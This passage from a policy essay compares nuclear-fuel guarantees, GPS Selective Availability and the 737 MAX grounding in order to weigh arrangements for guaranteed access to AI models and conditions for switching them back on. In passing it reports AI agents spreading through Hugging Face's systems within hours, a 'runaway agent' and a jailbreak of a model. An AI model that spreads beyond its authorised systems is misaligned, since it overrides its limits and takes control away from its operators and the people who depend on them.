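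Regulators disagreed about whether to ground the aircraft after the second crash. China grounded it the next day, and Britain, the European Union and many others followed on 12 March. That evening the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, said it had found no basis for grounding it. On 13 March Canada cited new satellite data that suggested similarities between the two flights. The FAA grounded the aircraft later that day, citing the satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

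The grounding applied to every 737 MAX, so no airline could suspect the FAA of singling it out. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. In August 2020 the FAA published its proposed conditions for return to service and invited public comment. The final version, issued that November, required airlines to install new software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one, separate certain wires, test the sensors and make a test flight with each aircraft. Pilots also needed new training, including simulator time.

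The European regulator did its own review rather than simply accept the FAA's verdict, and let the MAX return in January 2021. China issued its conditions in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. Some observers suspected that politics had prolonged the delay, because China and the United States were in a long trade dispute. Publishing conditions makes such a suspicion easier to test, because Boeing and the airlines can show which ones they have met, but it does not force a government to act promptly.

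The grounding of the 737 MAX forced airlines to cancel flights and keep older aircraft in service, and Boeing set aside more than $8 billion to compensate them. Some airlines cancelled orders, though the pandemic makes it hard to tell why. But airlines did not start looking for aircraft that no regulator could ground. The owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 MAX jets in June 2019, while the grounding was still in force, and Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020.

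This is partly because a grounding gives a government little leverage over foreign airlines. The FAA's order covered American airlines and flights in American territory, and could not stop a French airline from flying within Europe. To pressure Russian airlines in 2022, the United States and its allies used sanctions and export controls to cut off aircraft and spare parts. Because they had these separate tools, they did not need to pretend that Russia's aircraft had become unsafe.

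### Who decides, and what is left

The three arrangements differ in ways that matter to a buyer:

| | Nuclear fuel | GPS | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Supplier governments decide on ordinary sales; the IAEA decides on releases from its bank | The US government | Each country's aviation regulator |
| Is the stop selective? | Usually, by country | Selective Availability was not; regional denial is | No, it covers every aircraft of the type |
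| Is the capability gone or only restrained? | Restrained by promises and certification | New satellites lack Selective Availability; regional denial remains | Restrained by law and published conditions |
| Is there a guaranteed substitute? | Yes, for eligible countries, but a small one | No, so Europe built one | No, though Boeing paid compensation |

Removing a capability built less trust than one might expect. The 2007 decision was about as firm as a commitment can be, since no later president could switch on a feature that the new GPS satellites lacked. But it covered only that feature, which the Pentagon no longer needed, and it came five years after Europe had decided to develop Galileo.

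Buyers seem to have been most comfortable with the grounding of the 737 MAX, even though regulators gave up none of their power and offered no substitute. The MAX had already crashed twice, which made the danger obvious, and each regulator answered to its own country. Buyers of nuclear fuel had agreed in advance to one reason for cutting off supply when they signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. No comparable treaty defines when an AI model is too dangerous to supply.

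### A reserve model

An AI version of the fuel bank would be fairly simple to set up. Like the trustee suggested earlier, an independent body could keep a copy of a developer's model, but it would also run the model for customers who had lost access for reasons unrelated to safety. This would have one advantage over the Kazakh bank, which could supply only one large reactor with a full core before restocking. With enough computers, the body could serve thousands of customers from one copy of a model.

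But a reserve model would go out of date much faster than uranium, which keeps for decades. After about seven months, it would offer little beyond the Chinese open-weight models that customers could already download, so the developer would have to keep supplying new versions. The developer's government could forbid this, which is Ritch's objection again. The body would also need computers outside that government's reach, much as the uranium bank's customers need a factory to make the fuel.

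A reserve would not help if the developer had stopped the model because it was dangerous, since the reserve copy would have the same fault. Uranium in Kazakhstan, by contrast, does not become unsafe when a customer elsewhere misbehaves. The body would have to decide whether to keep running the model, so it would need the technical skill to judge the danger as well as the authority to release the model.

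### Published grounds for a licence

The enrichment bond is closer to what the EU wanted when it asked Washington for guaranteed access to American AI. Under a similar arrangement, the United States could promise not to withdraw a hosted model from a named ally except on published grounds, and an international body could certify that the ally met agreed conditions, such as preventing its companies from passing access to hostile armies. The IAEA's experience suggests that the guarantee should not require the ally to stop developing its own models, since that would make it look like a way of keeping the ally dependent.

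The published grounds would have to be much narrower than existing export law. The June order against Anthropic might have satisfied the bond's wording because Commerce's letter relied on published regulations, even if lawyers doubted that those regulations applied. A useful promise would also have to specify what level of risk justified a suspension and what evidence the government must show to the certifying body.

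A certifier that both sides trusted would be hard to find. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and watch them with cameras, so suppliers and buyers can often agree on the facts. The dangerous abilities a model shows depend on how hard testers try to bring them out, and few organisations have the skill and access to test for them. In June the agencies that judged Anthropic's fixes belonged to the government that had ordered the shutdown, and METR had to investigate the Hugging Face attack on terms that OpenAI had accepted.

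The 737 MAX also shows that a capable regulator is not enough if the manufacturer controls the information. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. An AI regulator would depend at least as heavily on what developers chose to tell it.

### Conditions for switching a model back on

A regulator could easily copy the FAA's practice of publishing conditions for a return to service. In June, for instance, officials could have announced that Fable 5 would return once a new classifier blocked the reported jailbreak in 99 per cent of attempts. Customers would have known what they were waiting for, and outsiders could have asked whether other companies' models met the same standard.

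Such conditions work less well when nobody understands the fault. Boeing's engineers could find the part of MCAS that relied on a single sensor and rewrite it. Engineers cannot usually point to the part of a language model that makes it attack the wrong target, so they have to test its behaviour. If a model passes n randomly chosen tests without failing once, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below p, where

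(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so that p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail up to about three times in 10,000. At ten million requests a day, that would be up to about 3,000 failures a day. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when attackers are looking for cases the testers missed.

The same opacity makes it harder to check whether a supplier has kept a promise. If the United States had turned Selective Availability back on, anyone with a GPS receiver at a known location would soon have seen the error grow. A bank might have to check thousands of decisions to notice that its model had become slightly less accurate.

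Regulators could also divide authority over AI as they do over aircraft, with each country deciding whether a model may operate in its territory. This would protect people when a developer or its home government was too slow to act, as happened with aircraft when other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did. It would not protect them from an unjustified cut-off. Germany could order a developer to stop serving German customers, but if the US government ordered the developer to stop serving them, a German regulator could not turn the model back on. Aircraft buyers worry less about this because they already have the aircraft.

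None of these institutions could act fast enough to be the first to stop a runaway agent. The FAA took three days to act after the second crash, and the Director General would have to review a country's safeguards record before releasing any uranium. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours. Whoever runs the model would therefore have to stop it first and leave the review until afterwards. A hospital using the model mid-shift would still need its own backup.
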